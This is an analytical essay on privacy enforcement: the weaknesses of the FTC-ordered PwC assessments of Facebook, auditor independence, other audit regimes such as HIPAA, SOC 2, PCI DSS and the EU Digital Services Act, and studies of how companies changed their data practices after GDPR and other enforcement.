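Under the older FTC orders, the company chose the assessor, signed a contract with it and paid its fees. In 2015 the FTC's staff sent Facebook questions about the accounting firm PwC's latest report on the company. PwC replied in a letter to Facebook, which it called "our client", on the understanding that Facebook would forward it.

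The company also decided what the assessor would test. Its managers wrote "assertions", or broad claims about the privacy program, and listed the controls (procedures) that supported each one. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that its program had nine assertions and 61 controls. The assessor tested whether the controls existed and worked as described, so it had nothing to test for a risk that had no control.

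Gray (2018) warns in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that an assessor who reports having "tested" a control may only have asked employees about it. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), the accounting profession's rules require only a "reasonable basis" for an assessor's conclusion, and in practice a written policy often counts.

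PwC left out any business that Facebook had bought but ran independently, because the 2012 order required a program only for Facebook itself. Facebook bought WhatsApp during the period the 2015 report covers, but the FTC blacked out so much of the correspondence that outsiders cannot tell how PwC treated WhatsApp.

Facebook had to send the FTC its first report automatically, but later ones only on request. The Daily Herald noted that the public version of the 2017 report has 54 heavily redacted pages. Companies' contracts with their assessors are not public either, so outsiders cannot check what a company paid its assessor to examine.

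### PwC's reports on Facebook

PwC assessed Facebook four times under the 2012 order, and Protiviti made the first assessment under the 2020 order.

| Report | Period covered | Conclusion | Events in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2013 | To February 2013 | Controls effective, with a warning about device makers | Phone makers could retrieve private profile data |
| PwC, 2015 | February 2013 to February 2015 | Controls effective | Aleksandr Kogan's quiz app collected data on millions of users |
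| PwC, 2017 | February 2015 to February 2017 | Controls effective | Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had the data |
| PwC, 2019 | February 2017 to February 2019 | Review unfinished, but controls not effective | The scandal broke and the FTC investigated |
| Protiviti, 2021 | October 2020 to April 2021 | Foundations in place, with gaps and weaknesses | Facebook started its rebuilt program |

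In its 2017 report, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough "to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. The opinion, reproduced in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), said the controls had worked "in all material respects", which allowed PwC to leave out problems it considered minor. PwC also based the opinion on the program "set forth in Management's Assertion", so it was confirming that Facebook's procedures worked as Facebook had described them. Its job did not include checking whether Facebook obeyed privacy laws.

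One of those procedures shows how PwC could miss Kogan's app. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the FTC for the reports, the 2015 and 2017 reports both state that Facebook required developers to accept its policies before they received non-public data. An assessor could check a hundred developers, find that all of them had accepted the policies and record no exceptions, even if one was passing the data on. To catch that developer, Facebook would have needed a control that checked what developers did with the data.

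PwC's silence about the transfer itself is harder to excuse, because PwC dated its report April 12, 2017, sixteen months after the Guardian's story. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* observed that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the transfer. If it had not, the assessment depended on a company volunteering its own failures. If it had, PwC apparently did not think the misuse of millions of people's data affected its conclusion. PwC may also have discussed the transfer in a passage that the FTC blacked out, but then the FTC would have known about it and taken no visible action for almost a year.

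The FTC did read the report. Its staff wrote to Facebook on June 1, 2017, but their questions were about newly acquired companies, as they had been two years earlier. Facebook and PwC replied in July that PwC had tested how Facebook handled acquisitions. EPIC found no sign that the FTC inquired further.

The same correspondence contains a better example of supervision. In April 2016, Facebook told the FTC about Account Kit, a tool that let people log in to other apps with a phone number or email address. FTC staff warned that a link to Facebook's general policies would not be enough to tell people about "an unexpected use of personal information", such as using login details for advertising. Three years later, the FTC accused Facebook of using phone numbers that people had provided for security to target advertising. A few officials, by looking at how one product would appear to users, had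 come closer to that problem than PwC did anywhere in the public parts of its reports.

### A warning that led to an easier test

PwC did find one serious weakness early, in 2013. Facebook gave companies such as Apple, BlackBerry and Samsung special access to profile data so that Facebook would work on their devices. These companies had to complete a certification process, but PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked what they told it. PwC warned that this lack of monitoring made it harder to notice when a manufacturer had implemented privacy settings incorrectly.

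Facebook responded by changing the control. For the next two assessments, it required manufacturers only to agree to its data use policy, according to a 2018 letter from Facebook that MLex describes. PwC tested the new control and found no exceptions. In June 2018 the New York Times reported that some manufacturers had been able to retrieve information even about people who thought they had blocked such sharing. Facebook argued that its order allowed this because the manufacturers were its service providers.

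An assessor noticed a problem five years before journalists did and told the FTC. The problem was missing from later reports because Facebook had replaced a demanding test with an easier one, as the rules allowed. The FTC had the 2013 report and could have asked why the problem no longer appeared.

PwC's last report, by contrast, found that Facebook had not properly authorised developers, vetted new products or managed privacy training, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Facebook also lacked an adequate procedure for detecting, handling and reporting privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders. PwC could not complete the review but wrote that, if it had, it would have concluded that the controls were ineffective.

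PwC probably looked harder this time, though Facebook's program may instead have got worse after 2017. Several of these failings match what had gone wrong with Kogan's app in 2014 and 2015. The same firm, working under the same order, could evidently find them once Congress, the press and the FTC were watching. PwC also had less to lose by reporting them. When it delivered the report to Facebook in June 2019, Facebook had already told investors to expect an FTC penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion.

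### What the critics said, and the replies

Chris Jay Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had criticised the system before the scandal. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments* summarises his 2016 article, which examined reports on Google and on TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras. He argued that policymakers mistook assessments for formal audits, and that this let both the FTC and the companies present assessments as an effective tool. He also pointed out that writing them was a lucrative and growing business for accounting and security firms. Regulators in other countries relied on the FTC's oversight, so the weakness also affected people outside the United States.

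Gray looked at the reports in more detail. Google's assessment covered seven points, such as having a written privacy program, assigning employees to it and adjusting it when the business changes. Almost any large company could pass on all seven. The redacted 2012 report was only 22 pages long, although Google had 30,000 employees and products ranging from email to video. The report covered the period when Google was bypassing Safari's cookie settings, but its public text does not mention this.

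Gray also thought the assessors had left out the most important step, mapping where personal data enters a company, where the company stores it and who receives it. Facebook's engineers later said they could not fully trace data through the company's systems, which suggests a map would have been very hard to draw. But an assessor who tried would have discovered that difficulty, which was probably more important than anything on Google's seven-point list.

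The accountants' institute had published detailed privacy principles that the assessors could have used, but they assessed Google and Facebook against the companies' own lists instead. The institute only recommended its principles, so the companies could depart from them and still meet the orders' requirement for generally accepted procedures.

Albert Gidari, a lawyer who represented Google in the FTC's 2011 investigation, disagrees that assessments do not work. In Axios' *Privacy smokescreen* (2019), he argues that companies take them seriously because failures can lead to dismissals and prosecutions. He also says that nobody could regularly conduct formal audits of dozens of products.

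Gidari's second point is true of a complete audit, but an auditor can examine a sample. Suppose a company has 50 products, five of which have a serious privacy flaw, and an auditor picks ten at random and tests them thoroughly. The auditor has about a 69% chance of picking at least one flawed product. The company would not know in advance which ten the auditor would pick, so it would have a reason to take care with all 50. His first point is harder to judge, because improvements that an assessment prompts inside a company may never become public.

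IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* (2018) quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, defending the wider system. She said enforcement went "far beyond what can be gleaned from an isolated assessment". Consent orders let the agency demand documents and conduct its own inquiry, and in 2017 it penalised Upromise, a college savings service, partly for submitting assessments that were too narrow. But David Vladeck, who predicted in 2012 that auditors would make sure companies kept their privacy promises, told MLex in 2019 that if the orders were being written now, "we probably would write them differently".

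A weak report can also do harm. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the FTC's 2015 action against LifeLock, an identity protection company, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. If the FTC had accepted her view, companies would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient assessor. But Facebook had to pay a $5 billion penalty despite its three clean reports.

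### What changed in the 2020 order

In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down one of the FTC's data security orders because it was too vague to enforce. The FTC then told its staff to look for ways to strengthen its orders, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*. Facebook's 2020 order addresses almost every problem in PwC's reports.

Assessors can no longer rely mainly on what management tells them, and Facebook must tell both them and the FTC when it confirms that outsiders have misused data. If this reporting rule had applied in 2015, PwC and the FTC should both have learned of the Cambridge Analytica transfer soon after Facebook confirmed it.

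Facebook can still replace one safeguard with another, but if it does so partway through an assessment period, the assessor must judge the new safeguard for the time it was in effect and separately explain the basis for that judgment. The FTC can obtain the assessor's working papers within ten days, and the assessor may not withhold them as confidential. Facebook can remove the assessor only if a majority of its independent privacy committee agrees.

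Facebook still chooses and pays the assessor, but the first report under the new order, by Protiviti, was more critical than PwC's first three. Protiviti tested more safeguards than PwC had in early 2019. According to Facebook, Protiviti's comments led to immediate changes in several cases. Protiviti also found that the company needed to document its compliance more rigorously and rely more on automated checks.

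The FTC also used the assessor's findings this time. Appel (2023) reports that the alleged violations behind the proposal to tighten Meta's order came to light after the assessor found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's program. This is true of the complaint about the program as a whole, but Meta's own staff found the two programming errors that the FTC also cited.

The public has learned much less than the FTC. For *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Swift (2021) obtained further sections of Protiviti's report, which suggested that Facebook had changed its practices on face recognition and in other areas. But Swift still could not judge whether Facebook fully complied. The FTC had removed even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and the number of people it interviewed. Those figures would help readers judge how thorough the review was, and it is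 hard to see how a competitor could use them.

### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose that 30% of companies have a serious privacy failing, and that sound companies pass an assessment 95% of the time. If failing companies pass 80% of the time, then among 1,000 companies, 665 sound ones and 240 failing ones will pass. A company that passes therefore has about a 27% chance of having a serious failing, only slightly below the 30% rate among all companies. If failing companies pass only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%.

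| Chance of a serious failing | Lenient assessor (80% of failing companies pass) | Strict assessor (20% pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 30% | 30% |
| After one clean report | 27% | 8% |
| After three clean reports | 20% | 0.4% |
| After one critical report | 63% | 87% |

The third row counts each report as an independent attempt with the same chance of catching the problem. That gives Facebook's three clean reports too much weight. If PwC missed a problem in 2015 because no control dealt with it, PwC would probably miss it again in 2017 for the same reason, and the second report would add almost nothing to the first.

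The last row shows why a critical report deserves attention even if the assessor is lenient. If an assessor rarely finds fault and its client would prefer that it find none, it has usually seen something serious when it criticizes. PwC's 2013 warning about device makers was therefore much better evidence than its overall conclusion.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real pass rates for privacy assessments. To measure them, a regulator would have to recheck a random sample of companies independently and compare the results with the assessors' reports. Researchers have done this for industrial pollution.

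### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, much as Facebook chose and paid PwC. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

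The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. If every plant that failed its audit really was over the limit, a plant that passed still had a 56% chance of being over it, only slightly less than the 59% for all plants.

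Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. This is rare evidence that more honest auditing can change what companies do as well as what auditors write. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecking.

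### What may not transfer to data

Auditors in Gujarat measured a physical quantity against a numerical limit, and an engineer with the same instrument could check the result. A privacy assessor often has to judge whether a safeguard is "reasonable" or a notice is clear. Two honest assessors can disagree about that, so a regulator could not simply pay them for accuracy.

Some privacy questions have answers that a second person can check. An engineer can create a test account, delete a photo from it and search the company's servers for the photo after the deletion deadline. A tester could have exposed one of Facebook's programming errors by setting up two accounts as friends, ceasing to use a game on one, and checking whether the game still received that account's data through the other. A regulator could repeat a random sample of such tests to check whether the assessor had reported the results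 honestly.

Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had many plants and many auditors. Only a few firms have the staff to assess a company the size of Meta, and some of them sell it other services or hope to. A firm assigned at random might still go easy on Meta to win other work. The assessments also cost far more than a smokestack inspection. James Kohm, the head of the FTC's enforcement division, predicted in 2011 that one could take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

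Finally, a plant has a reason to clean up only if it thinks the regulator will act on an honest reading. Facebook's device-maker problem shows that very little may change even when a regulator receives an honest warning.

Central payment looks more feasible. Gray argued that the FTC could hire and direct assessors itself while the company paid them, and that the federal law on money received by agencies would not prevent this. The FTC has already taken steps in that direction. Its order against Herbalife, which sells nutrition products, lets the agency object to the auditor's work plan and budget and dismiss the auditor. Its second order against Upromise lets the agency approve the scope and design of an assessment in advance.

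### Health records, SOC 2 reports and card payments

In the United States, the Office for Civil Rights enforces the health privacy law HIPAA and conducts audits itself. A 2009 law requires it to audit hospitals, insurers and their contractors periodically. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 207 organisations, which had no say in who examined them.

These audits were independent but narrow. In November 2024 the health department's inspector general reported that they had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. None of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards, such as locks on server rooms or controls on who can open a file. The inspector general also recommended that the office make sure organisations fix the problems it finds. The office disagreed, saying that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan. It has since begun a new round of 50 audits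 focused on the rules most relevant to hacking and ransomware.

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, an attestation under the American accountants' rules. Gray thought Google's and Facebook's assessments were probably of this kind. For a Type 1 report, an accountant assesses whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company decides whether to include privacy. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 report even if no accountant has looked at how it uses customers' data. The full report lists the tests and any exceptions, so buyers learn much more from reading it than from the advertisement.

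The card industry has much more specific rules than either. Any business that accepts cards is expected to meet its security standard, PCI DSS. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite a survey by the telecoms company Verizon in which 43.4% of organisations fully complied in 2020, 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. They attribute the 2023 figure to companies preparing for a new version of the standard.

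The bank that processes a shop's card payments normally monitors the shop's compliance, and it may lose the shop as a customer if it is too strict. Park and Hastings recommend an independent authority and public disclosure of who complies. Their figures don't establish that the banks' conflict of interest causes the low compliance, because the demanding standard and the small penalties, reportedly $5,000 to $100,000 a month, could also explain it. Full compliance is also a strict measure, since a business that misses one requirement counts the same as one that misses fifty.

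### Newer duties in China, California and the EU

Three newer sets of rules require audits of companies even if they have done nothing wrong. Under Chinese rules in force since May 2025, a company that handles the personal data of more than 10 million people must audit its compliance with the data protection law at least once every two years, and it can use its own staff. If the authorities find a serious risk or a large breach, they can order an audit by an outside firm. The same firm may not audit a company more than three times in a row, which limits how close the two can become, but the company still chooses the firm, and the rules do not require the reports to be published.

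California's rules, which took effect in January 2026, require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant security risk. Like Facebook's order, they bar auditors from relying primarily on management's assertions. The auditor can be an employee but must be independent of the people who run the security program. An executive must certify to the state's privacy agency that the business completed the audit, but the business submits the report only if the agency asks for it. The largest businesses have until April 2028 to finish their first report, so there are no results yet.

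The EU's Digital Services Act goes furthest in making audits public. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, though they can remove confidential information. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous year, and can audit it for at most ten years in a row. Most of the act's duties concern content and advertising, but the audits also cover its ban on using personal data to target ads at children.

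The auditor must reach a conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Clean overall opinions should therefore be rarer and more informative than under the older FTC orders. A negative overall opinion is less informative by itself, because a platform can get one for either a minor or a major lapse. Since the first reports came out in late 2024, readers have been able to look up the individual duty and see what the auditor examined. Facebook's users still cannot do this with the assessments of its privacy program.

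## What happened to data practices after enforcement

Assessors' reports under FTC orders are mostly secret, but researchers can measure some data practices without a company's help. They can count the trackers on a website, read its privacy policy, or check whether its cookie banner lets people refuse. Many studies of this kind compare companies before and after May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. They show how companies responded to a new law, not to enforcement, because authorities issued few fines at first. To isolate the effect of enforcement, researchers need to compare companies that face the same law under different regulators, or observe a practice before and after a particular order.

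### Less data in storage

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates the GDPR's effect using billing records from a cloud-computing provider, which rents out storage and processing power. It compares 37,304 firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed, so a trend that affects both equally cancels out. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored about 26% less data and did about 15% less computing than similar American firms, after adjusting for the gap between the groups before the law.

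These falls are relative to American firms. If American firms had doubled their storage over the period, a European firm with the average response would still have increased its own by about 48%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive to hold, counting security, record-keeping, deletion requests and the risk of penalties. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. Across the EU, that adds up to €18.1 billion a year, more than twenty times the average annual total of fines up to late 2023. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which supports O'Sullivan's complaint that the GDPR favours big companies.

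The provider's records show how many gigabytes a firm kept, but not whether the data concerned people or what the firm did with it. The sample also excludes multinational companies, so it cannot show how Meta or Google responded. But a company cannot leak or misuse data it no longer holds, and a fall this large suggests that the GDPR produced more than paperwork.

Liu (2024), in *Value of Data to U.S. Public Firms*, found a similar pattern among 2,371 American companies. Those with larger legal departments reduced their data processing by 11% relative to the others after the GDPR, and their sales fell by 1.2%. Companies with more lawyers may have understood the law sooner, but they probably differ in many other ways too.

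### Trackers fell at the deadline and then returned

Websites use outside vendors to show advertisements, count visitors and host videos, and many of them track people from site to site. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites had cut their links to vendors by 15%. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the law taking effect. By the end of the year, the number of links was back to its old level.

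European authorities did not fine any company in this industry until the end of 2020, so the rebound is what Becker's model would predict. Website operators prepared for possible punishment, saw that none came, and went back to using vendors. But vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, and the researchers had no clean comparison group. Some of the rebound may be ordinary growth, which even without the GDPR would have taken the total well above its old level.

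*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking increased in both groups, but publishers under the GDPR ended up with about four fewer trackers each (14.79%) than expected from the comparison group. That implies about 27 trackers per publisher without the law and 23 with it. A visitor would hardly notice the difference, although the law had the most effect on trackers that collect and share personal data.

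The two studies' findings on advertising differ. Johnson and colleagues found that links to advertising vendors fell by 24% and were still 6% below their old level at the end of 2018, while Miller and colleagues found only a limited effect on advertising trackers. The studies covered different websites and periods and classified trackers differently, so it's hard to say which is closer to the truth.

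The law also helped the largest vendors at first. Websites that dropped vendors tended to keep Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17% in the first week. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of the year, but concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3% higher than before the law. A website owner trying to reduce legal risk may prefer a vendor with a large compliance department, even if that vendor collects more data. People's data then goes to fewer companies, and each company holds more of it.

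### Fewer breaches, perhaps

*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) examined whether the GDPR, which also covers companies outside Europe that handle Europeans' data, made American companies more secure. The sample contained 1,013 American firms, according to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki teaches. The comparison group was firms in healthcare, banking and insurance, which already had stricter data protection laws. The firms exposed to the GDPR invested more in data protection and had about ten fewer breaches a year than the comparison predicted, mainly because hacking and malware caused fewer of them.

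The comparison group is a weak point because if hackers turned to hospitals and insurers after 2018, breaches there would rise, and other companies would seem to have improved without doing anything. The researchers could also count only reported breaches, so a company that kept quiet for fear of a fine would look more secure. The extra spending makes a real improvement more plausible, since a company that only wanted to hide breaches would have little reason to invest in preventing them.

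Publicity without penalties seems to have less effect. Every American state passed a law between 2003 and 2018 requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, but *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no systematic evidence that these laws reduced breaches. The reasoning behind them is that customers will leave a careless company. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined a large breach at an American retailer and found no evidence that its revenue fell. If shoppers stay with a retailer they could easily replace, users of a social network are even less likely to leave. Companies may therefore often lose almost nothing beyond the fine, although supporters of deterrence hope such losses will make up for legal limits on fines.

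### The same law under different regulators

Britain changed its enforcement powers in two steps, which lets researchers compare the effects of making fines easier to impose with the effects of making them larger. Since 2015 the data protection authority, the ICO, has not had to prove substantial damage or distress before imposing certain fines. In 2018 the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is greater. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, used more than 5,000 ICO actions to identify the industries the authority dealt with most. They compared job advertisements in those industries with those in industries it rarely dealt with, within the same local labour markets.

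After the first change, the share of advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% in the heavily regulated industries relative to the others. After the second, the increase reached 52%. The change was significant only among firms that relied heavily on data. However, the rate at which new firms entered the exposed industries fell by up to 12%, and the rate at which firms closed rose by up to 13%.

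This is some of the best evidence that stronger enforcement leads companies to spend money on protecting data. But the 2015 change amended the rules on electronic communications to make it easier to fine companies for nuisance calls and texts, and it's not obvious why that would lead a company to hire security staff. Perhaps managers took it as a sign that the ICO was getting tougher in general. Or data-heavy industries may have been hiring security staff anyway because attacks on them were increasing, in which case the study overstates the effect of enforcement. An advertisement for a security engineer also doesn't show that customers' data became safer.

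Germany allows a different comparison, because its 16 state authorities enforce the GDPR with very different budgets. For *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (2024), Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato collected more than 585,000 versions of privacy policies from over 75,000 German firms between 2014 and 2021. The GDPR requires a policy to contain certain information and to be easy to read. Officials can check the information against a list, but they must judge for themselves whether the policy is easy to read.

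Firms responded mainly to the disclosure requirement, which officials could easily check. Their privacy policies covered 50% more topics, and the amount of relevant text grew by 80%. Readability barely changed, and the two scores used to measure it moved in opposite directions. In states with better-funded authorities, readability declined less, but disclosure was no greater. A better-funded authority probably has the resources to check the vaguer duty to write readably as well, and firms seem to anticipate this. The study measured only the policies, not what firms did with the data.

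*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) examines cases in which companies failed to delete personal data when the GDPR required it. The paper draws design advice from the 205 such violations that authorities found in the law's first five years, then applies it to the cases of the sixth year. The advice would have fully prevented 80% of the sixth-year cases, so most of these companies had made a mistake that an authority had already punished elsewhere. The study cannot show how often companies learn from others' penalties, because those that did learn do not appear among the cases. But it suggests that many engineers follow enforcement decisions less closely than Solove and Hartzog say privacy lawyers do.

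### France and the reject button

Before 2022, people who visited Google or Facebook in France could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. In January 2022, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook over this practice. The CNIL also gave both companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of delay, according to Hunton's *CNIL fines big tech companies 210 million euros for cookie violations*.

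Both companies complied. Facebook added a button labelled "only allow essential cookies", SecurityWeek reported, and the CNIL closed that case in July 2022. Google announced a new banner in April 2022. The order covered only users in France, but Google introduced the new design across the EU, and Meta made similar changes in other countries. The penalty for ignoring the order was €100,000 a day, or €36.5 million a year, much less than the fine Google had just received, so the daily penalty alone is unlikely to explain why Google complied. Anyone could check the page for the button, so continued disobedience would have been obvious and would have invited a larger fine.

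The fines may also have affected websites that the CNIL never investigated. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Toubiana works at the CNIL, which has an interest in the result. Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, 2.94% offered a reject option in September 2018 and 30.66% did in September 2024. In France, 16% more sites had complied by March 2022, and another 22% by September. The French sample has only 81 sites, so each one counts for more than a percentage point.

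The timing suggests that the fines had more effect than official advice. The CNIL had published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, and websites had until March 2021 to comply, but Dimova and colleagues saw no similar jump after either date. Across countries, however, compliance correlates more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cookie cases (0.42). Denmark has the highest share of sites with a reject option, 60.61%, and the researchers' database lists 15 Danish cases but no fines. In Slovakia the share is 42.74%, although the database contains no Slovak cases or guidance. Some websites may copy their neighbours or use the same banner in several countries.

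| Country | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Fines recorded | Guidance published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.61% | 15 | None | Yes |
| Spain | 43.24% | 74 | €37 million | Yes |
| Slovakia | 42.74% | None | None | No |
| France | 41.98% | 43 | €645 million | Yes |
| Poland | 20.25% | 2 | €40,000 | No |
| Lithuania | 14.13% | None | None | No |

Other surveys find that reject buttons became more common around the time of enforcement. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months and reports that the share with a "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points after enforcement events, with no sign that the rise had begun earlier. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a rise from 15% to 48% between 2021 and 2022 in the share of banners with both accept and reject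 buttons on the first page. That is much higher than the figure from the web archives, probably because the surveys chose different websites and detected banners differently.

A reject button on a cookie banner prevents tracking only when visitors press it. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found that when one supplier of cookie banners added the button, people used it in about 20% of cases. If that rate held everywhere and 31% of banners had the button, it would stop tracking on about 6% of visits to sites with banners. Some websites also seek consent by asking visitors to accept tracking or pay. *Using Salient Object Detection* found such paywalls on 6.3% of European sites, whereas the first study of them had found 0.7%.

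The change at Google was narrow too. Google fixed the cookie banner that the CNIL's order described, but had a similar problem on a different screen. The CNIL closed the order in July 2023, and GRC Report's *Closing of Injunction Against Google LLC and GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED* notes that this did not certify the new banner as lawful. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly because Google had steered people creating an account towards cookies for personalised advertising. It was Google's third large French cookie fine in five years, after €100 million in 2020 and €150 million in 2022. Bertrand du Marais, a CNIL commissioner, told MLex that heavy sanctions have influenced companies' behaviour.

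### Children's videos on YouTube

In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and New York that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. The settlement required YouTube to let channel owners label videos made for children. From January 2020 Google went beyond this requirement by treating every viewer of a labelled video as a child. It stopped showing personalised advertising on those videos and switched off comments and some notifications.

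Personalised advertisements earn more than general ones, so this reduced the income of people who make children's videos. *COPPAcalypse?*, by Garrett Johnson and three colleagues, compared children's channels with others among 5,066 popular American channels. Children's channels produced 13% less content after the change, and their views fell by 22%. Some creators switched to videos for older audiences. The largest children's channels gained a bigger share of the remaining content and views.

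YouTube really did change its practice, since a purely formal change would not have cut views by a fifth. But much of the loss fell on creators who had not broken the law, while the $170 million settlement was about 0.1% of Google's revenue that year. The drop in views may have come less from the change in advertising than from the loss of other features, such as notifications, because viewers who aren't notified of a new video are less likely to watch it. It is harder to tell whether children were better off, because the study counted videos and views, not the data YouTube collected.

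The new system depends on uploaders labelling their videos honestly. In 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC alleged that it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, which allowed personalised advertising on them. Outsiders can spot a mislabelled cartoon by watching it, but it is much harder for them to tell whether YouTube uses data from a correctly labelled video. In 2023 the research firm Adalytics reported signs of personalised advertising on children's channels, and Google denied it. Neither could settle the dispute with evidence the public could check.

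### Meta's changing grounds for personalised advertising

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent, the need to carry out a contract, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's rights. When the law took effect, Meta stopped relying on consent for personalised advertising and claimed that the advertising was part of its contract with users, so accepting the terms of service meant accepting the advertising. The campaign group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, complained the same day.

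In January 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €390 million and rejected its argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising. The commission had at first accepted that argument, but the European Data Protection Board overruled it. Meta had three months to bring its advertising into line with the law. The commission did not specify what users should see on their screens, which left Meta room to decide how to comply.

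| Date | What Meta did | What prompted the next change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Relied on its contract with users | The Irish decision of January 2023 |
| April 2023 | Relied on legitimate interest, with a form for objecting | A ruling by the EU's highest court, then a ban that began in Norway |
| November 2023 | Asked users to consent or pay from €9.99 a month | Objections from the Board and the European Commission |
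| November 2024 | Cut the price to €5.99 and added a free version with less personalised advertising | A €200 million fine from the Commission in April 2025 |
| January 2026 | Due to offer a clearer choice between full and limited personalisation | |

The Commission fined Meta under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, for the period before the free version existed. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to offer users a new choice. People can now share all their data and get fully personalised advertising, or share less and get advertising with limited personalisation.

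For more than five years, Meta changed its legal argument while its advertising stayed much the same. The first free alternative based on less data arrived six and a half years after noyb complained. It is a real improvement for those who choose it, although Meta at first made it less pleasant by including ads that people could not skip. A critic could call this absorption, because Meta's lawyers found a new reading of the law each time an authority rejected the last one. A supporter of enforcement could reply that authorities rejected each argument in turn and Meta ended up offering something it had resisted from the start. Both descriptions fit, but the slow pace was also very profitable for Meta, which could keep earning from the old system in the meantime.

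### Orders that name a visible change

French users got the button within months of the decision, and YouTube changed its children's videos four months after the settlement. Meta took almost two years from the Irish decision to offer a free alternative, and three to offer the choice the European Commission wanted. The French order required a change anyone could see on a screen. The FTC's settlement required labels, which people can compare with the videos. Ireland's Data Protection Commission required a valid legal ground, which only lawyers and judges can assess, so each new argument from Meta led to another round of opinions and rulings.

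Meta also had more money at stake. Personalised advertising is its main business, whereas children's videos are a small part of Google's, and most people do not press a reject button. Meta would probably have fought a precise order too. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of an order's clarity from the effect of the money at stake. They do suggest that a vague order gives a company time, and that this matters most when each month of delay is worth a lot.

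Precise orders can also be too narrow. The CNIL got the button it asked for, but then had to fine Google over a different screen. Regulators can reduce this problem by combining a general duty with a few outcomes that anyone can test. For example, an order could require that refusing personalised advertising take a new user no more clicks than accepting it, on every screen that asks.

### What researchers cannot measure from outside

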